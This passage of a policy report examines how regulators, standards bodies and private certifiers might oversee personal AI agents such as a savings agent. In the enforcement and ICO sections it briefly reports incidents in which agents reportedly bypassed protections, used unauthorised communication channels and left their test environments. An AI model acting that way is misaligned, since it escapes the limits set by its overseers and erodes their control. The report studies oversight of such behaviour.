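**Manipulation.** The ban on manipulation in Article 5 covers every AI system, whatever its risk category, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But its conditions are demanding. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour,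 as long as the system had that effect. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

An agent that hid a two-year lock-in to earn commission, causing the saver to lose a house, might meet all of these conditions. The chatbot that promoted sponsored products probably would not, because although it changed many people's choices, a slightly worse purchase is rarely a significant harm. Favouring the top row of a page involves no manipulative technique. A seller who plants hidden text to fool a shopping agent is deceiving software, whereas the ban protects people's decisions.

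### Proving what went wrong

A right against a company is of limited use to someone who can't prove the company did anything wrong. The saver never sees the accounts the agent discarded, and the company holds the logs. The European think tank interface adds that when agents behave unpredictably, it is hard to show that anyone could have prevented a particular harm. AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove.

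Regulators can show that an agent is biased more easily than individuals can, because they can repeat a test. Suppose five accounts are equally good and one pays the agent's developer a commission. A saver who ends up with that account can't prove the commission influenced the choice, since an unbiased agent picking at random would choose it one time in five. If a regulator made the same request 500 times, it would expect such an agent to choose that account about 100 times. If the agent chose it 150 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

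Such a test would reveal a bias without anyone explaining how the model works. But a regulator needs the staff and interest to run it, and the agent needs to behave the same way in the test as in normal use.

US hacking law raises a different problem, which is proving intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authority. If an agent breaks into a system while pursuing a harmless goal, perhaps nobody intended the break-in. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases. Consumer law is easier to apply because it often doesn't require intent.

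### Companies in other countries

Many companies that make agents are based in the United States or China. The AI Act applies to them if they offer systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. UK consumer law also protects British customers of foreign businesses. These laws are hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the EU or UK.

Clearview AI, a US company that collected billions of facial images from the internet, shows how long enforcement can take. The ICO fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the ICO did have jurisdiction. Meta has more reason to cooperate because it has staff and customers in Britain, but someone who builds an agent from a downloaded model may be impossible to find.

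Reed and colleagues warn that if countries extend their rules to foreign developers, a developer could face overlapping and contradictory demands from many regulators, and its home government may object. They think these problems matter less in finance, where regulators coordinate closely, than for online content, where national laws differ sharply.

### Harm to judgment without financial loss

Agents can affect people without costing them money, for example by leading them to adopt a false belief, leave moral judgments to an AI or lose the ability to compare options. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) lists manipulation, lock-in and loss of agency among the risks of personalised AI, and considers the UK's consumer and competition laws a strong framework for dealing with them.

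Existing law largely covers manipulation in shopping. UK law treats a misleading practice as unfair if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, so the regulator need not prove that anyone lost money. According to CXM's *UK Regulator Reminds Businesses*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written that "effects on consumer decision-making, not the novelty of the technology" matter most.

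The framework offers weaker protection against loss of agency. These rules concern decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product, not personal decisions such as leaving a partner at a chatbot's urging. In the United States, the FTC can act against an unfair practice only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Ferguson relied on this requirement when he opposed the Rytr order. It would be difficult to show that gradually losing the ability to compare savings accounts is such an injury.

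The law's limited reach may be partly justified. People are free to take bad advice and to stop practising skills, and a regulator with power over every influence on their judgment would threaten their autonomy. But current law makes little distinction between people who choose to depend on an agent and people whose agent encourages dependence to keep them subscribed.

### Enforcement so far

Courts and regulators have rejected the argument that software is responsible for its own mistakes. *Who Owns the Agent?* recounts how an airline in effect blamed its chatbot for misinforming a customer, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer compensation in February 2024. This case and the Dutch one support the regulators' general position, but neither involved an agent that chose badly on behalf of its own user.

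Regulatory action over today's agents is at an earlier stage. Zweifel-Keegan cites late-September reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about similar incidents. It also reported that ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to protect personal data. Neely stresses that when the ICO announced this in October, it had imposed no penalties and found no breach.

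The CMA persuaded Meta to change its terms for Muse without bringing a case. A negotiated change can help users sooner than a lawsuit, but it sets no precedent, so other companies can't tell from it what a court would find unlawful.

Not all regulators claim that current law is enough. The law firm Bristows reports that the CMA doesn't favour sweeping new rules for now. But the ICO has acknowledged that the way companies train models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and has raised the issue with the government. It is also collecting evidence for guidance and a statutory code on agents. The consumer group Which? asked the FCA to consider whether it has the powers to act promptly when a new AI product harms people. Kobie reports in *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* that the Mills Review has since recommended expanding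 the FCA's powers.

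## How regulators work with companies before and after launch

When the CMA persuaded Meta to change its terms for Muse, it avoided a court case that could have taken years. Regulators get many changes this way, because a conversation usually costs both sides less than a lawsuit. Early contact could also reduce how far rules lag behind agents, since a regulator who sees a product before launch doesn't have to wait for complaints. But companies mostly decide whether to make contact, and regulators have few people who can test a model.

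### From first briefing to enforcement

Suppose a company wants to launch the savings agent in the UK. If it worked closely with regulators throughout, it would go through six stages, and each side would gain and give up something at each.

| Stage | What happens | The company | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early briefing | The company describes the agent before finishing it | Can fix problems cheaply, but reveals its plans | Learns what is coming, but may spend time on a product that never launches |
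| Authorisation | The FCA explains whether ranking accounts or moving money needs its permission | Avoids launching illegally, but may have to wait | Can refuse or set conditions, but has to commit itself to an interpretation |
| Supervised testing | A limited number of customers use the agent | Gets expert help, but exposes its failures | Sees how the agent behaves, but may appear to endorse it |
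| Launch | Anyone can use the agent | Earns money, but answers for the results | Can watch real use, but has less influence over the design |
| Monitoring | The company reports complaints and bad results | Can correct faults early, but may hand over evidence against itself | Finds harm sooner, but needs staff to read the reports |
| Changes or enforcement | The company changes the agent, or the regulator opens a case | Can avoid a fine by changing, but may lose a profitable feature | Helps users quickly if the company agrees, but sets no precedent |

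Before launch, the company could add the question "When will you need this money?" in an afternoon, but after launch it might have to trace thousands of savers and compensate those whose money was locked away.

Most early contact is voluntary, with two main exceptions. A company that needs the FCA's authorisation has to apply before it starts. Under UK data protection law, a company must also consult the ICO before using personal data in a way that would remain high-risk despite its safeguards. But the company assesses that risk itself, so it doesn't have to consult the ICO if it considers its safeguards adequate.

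Regulators have tried to make it easier for companies to contact them. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub to give companies advice from its four members, with agents as the first topic, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The ICO also invites companies to use its sandbox to build data protection into agents from the start (ICO's *Innovation opportunities*).

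### The letter to ministers

Not every company has accepted these invitations. On 16 November 2026, 17 days after their joint statement on existing law, the four regulators published a letter about personal AI agents to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. They wrote to update ministers on their joint work and to set out what they expected of companies bringing these products to market (DRCF, 2026).

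The regulators wrote in their letter that some companies had come forward early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes this sentence in *Latest Agentic Score* and gives Meta's Muse as an example of a personal agent. Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days after the letter. The regulators don't name any company in the sentence, so it isn't clear from it whether Meta was one of those that did not engage early or openly.

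The phrase "across the relevant regulators" suggests that some companies may have briefed one regulator but not another. The company behind the savings agent might discuss payments with the FCA but forget to tell the ICO how the agent reads bank statements. It might also withhold information deliberately to protect a launch date or keep its plans from competitors.

A public letter puts pressure on companies and warns ministers that voluntary contact is not working reliably, but it doesn't oblige anyone to attend a meeting. Loosemore adds that no senior figure in government has published a position on how agents may use public services on citizens' behalf. Unlike a shopper who dislikes a shop's rules for agents, someone whose agent is applying for a benefit can't go elsewhere.

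### What the ICO obtained from AI developers

In *Millions of UK AI users* (January 2026), the ICO credited its conversations with companies for changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of these changes stopped companies from using people's data until they could meet their legal obligations.

On 8 October the ICO announced the results of a larger programme, which Stan (2026) describes in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO chose 11 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. It considered their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to explain more clearly how they use people's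 data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more strictly.

The list includes DeepSeek, a Chinese company that might be hard to fine, so persuasion can sometimes work where enforcement might not. But the total of ten includes both changes companies have made and changes they have only promised, and the ICO is checking whether they keep those promises. Some companies may have planned these changes anyway, since other countries' data laws have similar requirements.

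The ICO paused its work with the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The investigation is still under way. The other ten companies could see what might happen if talks broke down, which probably made them more willing to cooperate.

The ICO has also started to look at agents. *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (Greenberg, 2026) describes the ICO's enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some of these, agents reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels, and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The ICO was responding to incidents that earlier contact had not prevented.

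To prepare for the next products, it opened a six-week call for evidence on the same day. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document on six themes:

- data security
- transparency
- accountability
- automated decision-making
- fairness and limits on reusing data for new purposes
- the legal grounds for using data

For each theme, the ICO described the problem, set out what it expects and asked companies how they handle it in practice. The document creates no new duties, but a careful company can already tell what the ICO is likely to accept in an agent's permissions or logs.

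The answers will feed into guidance and then into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Consultation may improve the code, but it also delays it. In early 2026 Slaughter and May expected the code that year, but the ICO was still collecting evidence on 20 November, so 2027 now looks more likely.

The ICO addressed the call mainly to developers, deployers, and legal and technical experts. Companies will know how their agents handle data, but they are less likely to volunteer that users don't understand what they have agreed to. The ICO is separately asking the public about personalised chatbots, including companion chatbots, and could also ask them about agents.

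### Testing agents with real customers

The FCA goes further than the ICO's talks by helping companies test AI before they release it widely, through two schemes for different stages of development. The Supercharged Sandbox is for companies that are still experimenting. FF News' *FCA Allows Firms to Experiment With AI Alongside NVIDIA* reports that any financial services firm can apply, and that the sandbox provides data, technical help, advice on regulation, and computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA speech on the next phase of fintech innovation* (2026) describes plans to expand it to more firms.

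The other scheme, AI Live Testing, is for companies that are ready to use their AI. When the FCA proposed the scheme, it received 67 responses from financial firms, technology companies, civil society and academics (FCA's *FS25/5* (2025)). Advai, a London company, provides the technical testing.

The FCA (2026) has named 15 participants in two groups. The first seven were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The next eight, which began testing in April 2026, are Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group, Palindrome and UBS. Lloyds is taking part through Scottish Widows, so the 15 places have gone to 14 businesses. Their projects include agents that make payments, support for people choosing investments, and software that detects money laundering.

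The FCA won't publish its evaluation until early 2027, so there is no public evidence yet that live testing makes products safer. Applications to its older Regulatory Sandbox and its Innovation Pathways service rose by 49% in a year. That shows companies find the FCA's help useful, but it doesn't measure whether customers benefit.

For the savings agent, a useful evaluation would show how many customers ended up with an account that didn't suit them, and whether that number fell after the company made changes. It would also track the agent after launch to see whether the test missed any problems. Even good results might not hold for other companies, because the FCA selected the participants from volunteers, and careless companies are less likely to apply.

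The second group is due to finish at the end of 2026. If METR's long-run trend holds, the length of task that agents can handle will more than double over those eight or nine months. A company may therefore launch with a different model from the one it started testing. Even a small update can make a test result invalid, as happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference suddenly changed in the mock shop. Companies could repeat the most important tests after every update, even long after they have left the scheme.

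### How the EU's sandboxes differ

The FCA chose to create its schemes and could close them, but the EU AI Act requires every member state to provide an AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states.

The Act also gives companies a stronger reason to be open about failures. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act during the test. The company still has to compensate anyone it harms. At the end, it receives a report it can use to help prove that its product complies with the Act. If the authority finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce, it can stop the test.

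Under this protection, if an authority approved a bad plan, customers could lose money and the company would pay no fine under the Act, although the customers could still claim compensation. But companies that fear a fine tend to hide problems, and regulators can't learn from problems they don't know about. The FCA has the advantage that its participants are already testing payment agents, while EU countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

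### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) and received 140 written submissions, most of them presumably written during the four-week consultation. The review also drew on other evidence, including a survey, focus groups and a comparison of other countries' approaches. It appeared on 6 July 2026 with seven recommendations, which the FCA's board can accept or reject.

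It mainly concludes that the existing rules are sound. Firms that responded wanted to know how the rules apply to AI, and none asked the FCA to change the regime that makes senior managers accountable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mills helped build the Consumer Duty and established firms have already paid to comply with it. Mills and the firms may still be right, given how long new rules take to make.

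Mills is more worried about what falls outside the FCA's remit. In the review's survey, about 26% of adults trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that formal routes to compensation would not apply. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will review the boundary of its powers within three to six months, or by early January 2027.

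Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab assess models itself, talk to developers during design, and publish what it learns, which would make the FCA less dependent on what companies tell it. The lab would not certify products. If it found that a new model favours headline interest rates, for example, it could warn every bank using that model. But many developers are outside the FCA's remit, so the lab would need their cooperation to see a model before release.

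Mills also proposes a free public service that uses AI to help people with savings, pensions and debt. Savers who can't afford the best model might otherwise get worse results without noticing, as people with the weaker agent did in Project Deal. The service would give them an alternative that has no commercial interests and doesn't depend on companies' good behaviour. Nobody has yet decided who would pay for it or run it.

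### Supervision by AI agents

Mills calls the review's most ambitious proposal an "agentic supervisory model". At present, a firm works out what the rules require, collects evidence and sends the FCA a report. Supervisors read it, compare it with their expectations and ask further questions. This can take months, and supervisors examine one firm at a time.

Under the new model, the FCA's own agents would sort the reports, check the evidence, draft questions and track unresolved problems. In time they might exchange information directly with firms' agents. Mills would let the FCA's agents recommend and prepare actions, but a human supervisor would make the important decisions. The FCA would not use the "observer" level of autonomy.

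The larger change would be to monitor many firms almost in real time. Applied to savings agents, it might work like this:

1. Banks and apps send the FCA records of what happened to customers soon after the event, in a common format.
2. Software combines these records with complaints, prices and advertising from the whole market.
3. It looks for changes that appear at many firms at once.
4. An agent suggests a cause, such as an update to a model that the firms share, and drafts a request for more information.
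5. A supervisor decides whether to send the request and what to do about the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why combining the data matters. Suppose 50 apps use the same model, and each moves savings for 2,000 customers a week. Normally 1% complain, or 20 customers per app. Then an update makes the model slightly worse, and the complaint rate rises to 1.2%, or 24 customers per app. No app's operator would notice the increase from its own data, because if customers complain independently, chance alone moves the weekly number by about 4.4 (one standard deviation, √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)).

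Across all 50 apps, the FCA would expect 1,000 complaints and see 1,200. The total has a standard deviation of about 31 from chance alone, so the increase of 200 is more than six standard deviations. Pooling data from *k* similar firms makes a shared fault √*k* times easier to distinguish from chance, or about seven times for 50 firms.

To detect whether agents were filtering out good accounts, the FCA would need to know which accounts each agent considered and why it rejected any of them, because complaints alone would not reveal the problem. It could also count how many customers tried to withdraw their money soon after an agent put it in an account that restricts withdrawals. Each record should include the model version, because without it nobody could trace a fault to an update.

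Not all firms keep such records, and those that do use different formats. Mills recommends studying the data more closely before the FCA commits itself, and suggests starting with the biggest risks. Large firms could probably connect their systems first, while smaller ones might need simpler methods and more time. The records would also reveal a lot about people's finances, so the FCA would have to protect the records, or collect only totals where it doesn't need individual cases.

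The system would still miss many agents that customers bring themselves, because a developer outside the FCA's remit doesn't have to send anything.

The FCA's agents could make the same mistakes as the agents they supervise, especially if both ran on the same model. Firms might also learn to word their reports to suit the FCA's software, much as rewritten product descriptions swayed some buying agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

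Supervisors who receive dozens of well-written drafts a day could also develop approval fatigue. The FCA could measure this by planting faulty drafts among the real ones.

False alarms would also take up staff time. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms. If its software checked each one daily and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would deal with 42 false alarms a day. Mills warns that the FCA will have to decide how much risk to tolerate, so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage firms from trying anything new.

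### Too few specialists

Using AI to supervise companies is attractive partly because regulators are short of staff. The FCA regulates 42,000 firms but has only 15 places in live testing. At 15 firms a year, it would need 67 years to test products from 1,000 of them.

The EU has a similar problem. Its AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose models across 27 countries, had a little over 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Only some of them could examine a model, because the staff included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also promotes AI research and adoption.

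Hiring more specialists is hard because AI companies can pay them far more. Regulators can buy expertise instead, as the FCA does from Advai. This gets tests done quickly, but much of the knowledge stays with the contractor. A regulator needs enough experts of its own to tell when a contractor or developer is wrong. Mills recommends more AI training for the FCA's staff, which would help with everyday supervision but won't teach many of them to test a frontier model.

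Regulators have so few people that they should probably spend most of their time on the models that many products share. Talking with the developer of one popular model could protect more savers than talking with the developers of fifty small apps.

### Closeness to industry and unequal access

Officials who work with the same companies for years may come to see problems as those companies do. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, a regulator serves the industry it supervises instead of the public. The FCA has a legal objective to support growth and competitiveness, and it has told the Prime Minister that it would avoid additional rules for AI. Its sandbox runs on technology from a company that profits when banks use more AI.

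None of this proves regulatory capture. The FCA had reasons to rely on its existing rules, and it doesn't supervise NVIDIA as a bank. UK regulators have also confronted large companies, as the ICO did when it investigated xAI. But outsiders can't judge what happens in private meetings. Regulators could reassure them by publishing whom they met, what changed as a result and which tests failed. They could also have different staff handle advice and enforcement, so that nobody has to investigate a product they helped to design.

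Large companies are better placed to benefit from engaging with regulators. They have lawyers to prepare for meetings with four regulators, and the regulators have good reason to see these companies first because they have the most customers. At least eight of the 15 live-testing places went to well-known banks and other large financial companies. Smaller businesses also got places, and the Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power they might not be able to afford.

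A company that takes part in testing with the regulator learns early what the regulator will object to, while its competitors have to guess. The FCA's promised report on good and poor uses of AI could reduce this advantage. If the report describes failed tests in enough detail, a small firm that never got a place could check its own agent for the same faults.

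## Technical standards and independent certification

The FCA has only 15 places in live testing, so it needs other people to check most agents. Technical standards make this easier because they turn general duties into requirements that anyone with the right skills can check. Certification adds an outside auditor, who checks a company or product against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes.

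Standards bodies have so far concentrated on agents' security and companies' internal procedures. They have done less work on whether people can still judge what an agent does for them, which is harder to measure.

### Turning a duty into a test

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not set a measurable threshold for effectiveness. VDE, a German engineering association, gives a "stop button" as one example of what the Article involves. A company could install a button that takes users a minute to find and still argue that it complies.

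Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard for chatbots that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. An inspector can easily check these limits, but they can serve censorship as well as safety, because the regulation behind the standard also tells developers to adhere to "core socialist values".

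European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-3, a standard on human oversight. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes headings on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias and reversing an AI's output. The table applies six of the headings to the savings agent, using invented requirements and numbers.

| Heading in the draft | Requirement for the savings agent | How an auditor checks it |
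|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The developer has assessed the risk that the agent locks away money the saver needs soon | Reads the assessment |
| Reaction timeframe | The agent tells the saver about a transfer to a restricted account 24 hours before making it | Orders 50 test transfers and times them |
| Overload | Savers get no more than five approval requests a week | Counts the requests in 1,000 users' logs |
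| Testing for automation bias | At least 90% of 200 test users refuse a planted request that conflicts with the date they need the money | Repeats the test with new users |
| Reverse | For 14 days, the saver can return the money to the old account without charge | Tries it with test accounts |
| Safe state | If a check fails or the saver doesn't reply, the money stays where it is | Disconnects the agent halfway through a task |

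The 90% pass mark is the hardest number to choose. Even the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would fail, because people using it refused only about three-quarters of unsafe requests. A committee that wanted agents on the market could choose 70% instead, accepting that three in ten people might approve the mistake. Engineers can measure the refusal rate, but they have no special authority to decide how much harm savers should accept.

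An agent could also meet all six requirements and still discard the best accounts before the saver saw them, so the standard would need to test how the agent filters accounts. An auditor could give the agent 500 invented savers with known needs and require it to show the best suitable account to at least 95% of them.

### What gives a standard force

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer gives companies a reason to follow them.

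JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a briefing from the European Commission's research service, explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, AI systems that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then treat those systems as complying with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't. A company can use another method, but it has to show that its method is good enough.

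Certifying that a system meets a standard doesn't always involve an independent auditor. In *Regulatory Markets*, an earlier version of their paper, Hadfield and Clark (2023) noted that most providers of high-risk systems could certify themselves under the proposed AI Act. The final Act kept self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including credit scoring. A lender could therefore build a credit-scoring agent, follow the standard and declare that the agent complies.

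A bank could require certification by contract, refusing to connect to a budgeting app unless the app's agent had a certificate. Joshi and colleagues point out that US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, but still hold banks responsible for governing these systems. That gives US banks a particular reason to ask for certificates. These contracts don't cover agents that customers bring themselves.

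Insurers can offer companies lower premiums for using certified agents if certification reduces claims. Suppose an agent serves 10,000 savers and puts 2% of them in an unsuitable account, which costs each of those savers £500. If they all claim, the insurer pays £100,000. If certified agents make half as many mistakes, the insurer saves £50,000. The insurer also has good reason to abandon a standard that doesn't reduce claims.

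However, insurers count only the losses that people notice and the policy covers, so they miss harms such as people becoming worse at comparing accounts. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price coverage for agents, and some would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

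### Standards for agents in late 2026

Five efforts could shape how companies build and check agents.

| Effort | Who writes it | What it requires of agents | Does it address human judgment? | Who must follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from European countries' standards bodies | Nothing specific to agents, but its standards cover agents that count as high-risk | The oversight draft includes testing for automation bias | Nobody, but listed standards give a presumption of conformity |
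| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, working with industry | Nothing binding; it focuses on security, identity and compatibility | No | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | A government agency | Limited access, human approval at key points, testing and user training | Yes, including automation bias and lost skills | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | Nothing specific to agents; it covers how a company manages AI | Only through the company's own assessment of effects on people | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
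| AIUC-1 | A private company | Controls that auditors can test, such as preventing unauthorised actions | Not as a separate subject | Nobody, unless a customer or insurer requires it |

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Five years later, the committee completed its first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management, especially the duties in Article 17, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the consumer group ANEC contributed from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the standard's listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026.

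EN 18286 requires companies to have procedures for building and maintaining AI. A company can follow good procedures and still produce an agent that people can't oversee, so the draft standard on human oversight matters more for this question. The public comment period for that draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the standards on risk management, logging and transparency as under development.

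The oversight standard may be listed in the Official Journal only a few weeks before the first postponed high-risk duties begin. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the companion standard on logging went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for a year later. If the oversight standard also takes a year, it will appear in August 2027. The Official Journal listed EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, and the same wait would put the oversight standard's listing in November 2027. It could come sooner, since EN 18286 appeared about six months before the date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

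CEN and CENELEC have gained some time by letting AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. But comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If a consumer group spotted a weak test for automation bias, companies might still use that test for years. Meanwhile, companies can use interim guidance on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025).

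BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. A lender using such a system could therefore still change a safeguard after the developer had tested it.

In the United States, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims in February 2026: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST staff have since begun a series on identifying agents and controlling their access, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added ten voluntary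 practices for dealing with agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. This work would help when an agent breaks its limits, but not when it makes bad choices within them.

The NIST centre in charge changed its name this year from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues drafts, and later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven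 Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on a new one.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what each agent can access, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and test agents before and after launch. It also does the most to address human judgment. It warns of automation bias, recommends checking whether human oversight works, and notes that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over routine tasks. The framework sets no pass/fail criteria, so an auditor would have to add them before certifying anyone against it.

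**ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and audit itself. Outside auditors certify the company's management system, not a particular agent. A certified bank could decide in its own assessment that customers' growing dependence on its agent was acceptable. The work of getting certified may still be useful in Europe, because the draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. According to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), ISO is also preparing advice on human oversight, and comments on it closed in February 2026.

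The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, wrote the AIUC-1 standard specifically for them. Joshi and colleagues cite one of its controls, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". An auditor can test this by trying to make an agent exceed its limits. The standard doesn't specify how to stop the agent, so a company could use anything from a strict payment limit to a written instruction, which many models sometimes ignore. Certified companies must repeat technical tests at least every three months, which suits products that change with each model update. The start-up loses money if certified agents cause many insured losses, but it also has a reason to certify as many customers as it can.

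### Regulatory markets

Private organisations could take over more of the government's work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and published expanded versions in 2023 and 2026. For savings agents, their model might work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that no more than 2% of savers end up in an unsuitable account.
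2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this.
3. Every company that offers a savings agent must buy the services of one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. It might run its own software on a sample of the agent's decisions.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

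An ordinary certifier checks a company against someone else's standard, whereas a private regulator develops its own methods and can impose penalties.

The case for the model rests on speed and expertise. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't recruit enough engineers and that public bodies aren't good at inventing technology. Private regulators could attract investors and people who now work at AI companies. They could also try different methods at once. In one of the paper's examples, some regulators of facial recognition audit the training data, others test the results statistically, and one uses panels similar to juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, so a company could enter several markets through one regulator without those countries agreeing on a single rule.

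The idea has also won over Eric Schmidt, once a supporter of self-regulation, who called for a market in AI testing companies in 2024.

Hadfield and Clark add that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. For each regulator or company it checked, the government would need to sample about 2,000 random customers to distinguish a 3% rate of unsuitable accounts from the permitted 2%, if it accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the problem. That is about 20,000 customers for ten regulators, compared with two million for 1,000 companies.

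But an average can conceal one company's poor results. Suppose a private regulator supervises 100 equally large companies, of which 99 give 2% of customers an unsuitable account and one gives 30%. The overall rate is only 2.28%, and a sample of 2,000 customers would probably be too small to distinguish that from 2%. The government would therefore also need to check some companies directly.

### Objections to regulatory markets

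Companies that choose their own regulator may choose the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that every private regulator must achieve the outcome the government sets, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. A regulator would also have a reason to expose a competitor that cheated. This argument is good where the government can measure the outcome, as with unsuitable accounts, but much weaker for harm to people's judgment. Nobody knows how to set a target for that harm, so a private regulator can't lose its licence for missing one.

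There may also be too few customers. Hadfield and Clark accept that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they can't support several competing regulators. This approach therefore suits the many banks and apps that offer agents better than the few developers whose models those agents run on. The 2026 paper nevertheless uses frontier developers as its main example. In that example, developers would have to hire a licensed company to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, and a government expert group would judge whether the tests were good enough.

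Industry influence is already a problem in ordinary standard-setting, where large companies can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry groups supplied 60 to 65% of the responses to draft US accounting standards. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing AI standards could weaken the limits on agents. Mohanty proposes that publicly funded AI safety institutes lead an open process instead, at least for standards on identifying agents.

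Regulatory markets are partly meant to solve this problem by having elected governments decide the outcomes and leaving only the methods to private regulators. But AI companies could still lobby over the outcomes, and the largest would be valuable customers that a private regulator would be very reluctant to lose. Clark's employer would be one of the regulated companies. Hadfield and Clark recognise that regulators and companies could collude to cheat, and propose close monitoring and a credible threat to revoke licences.

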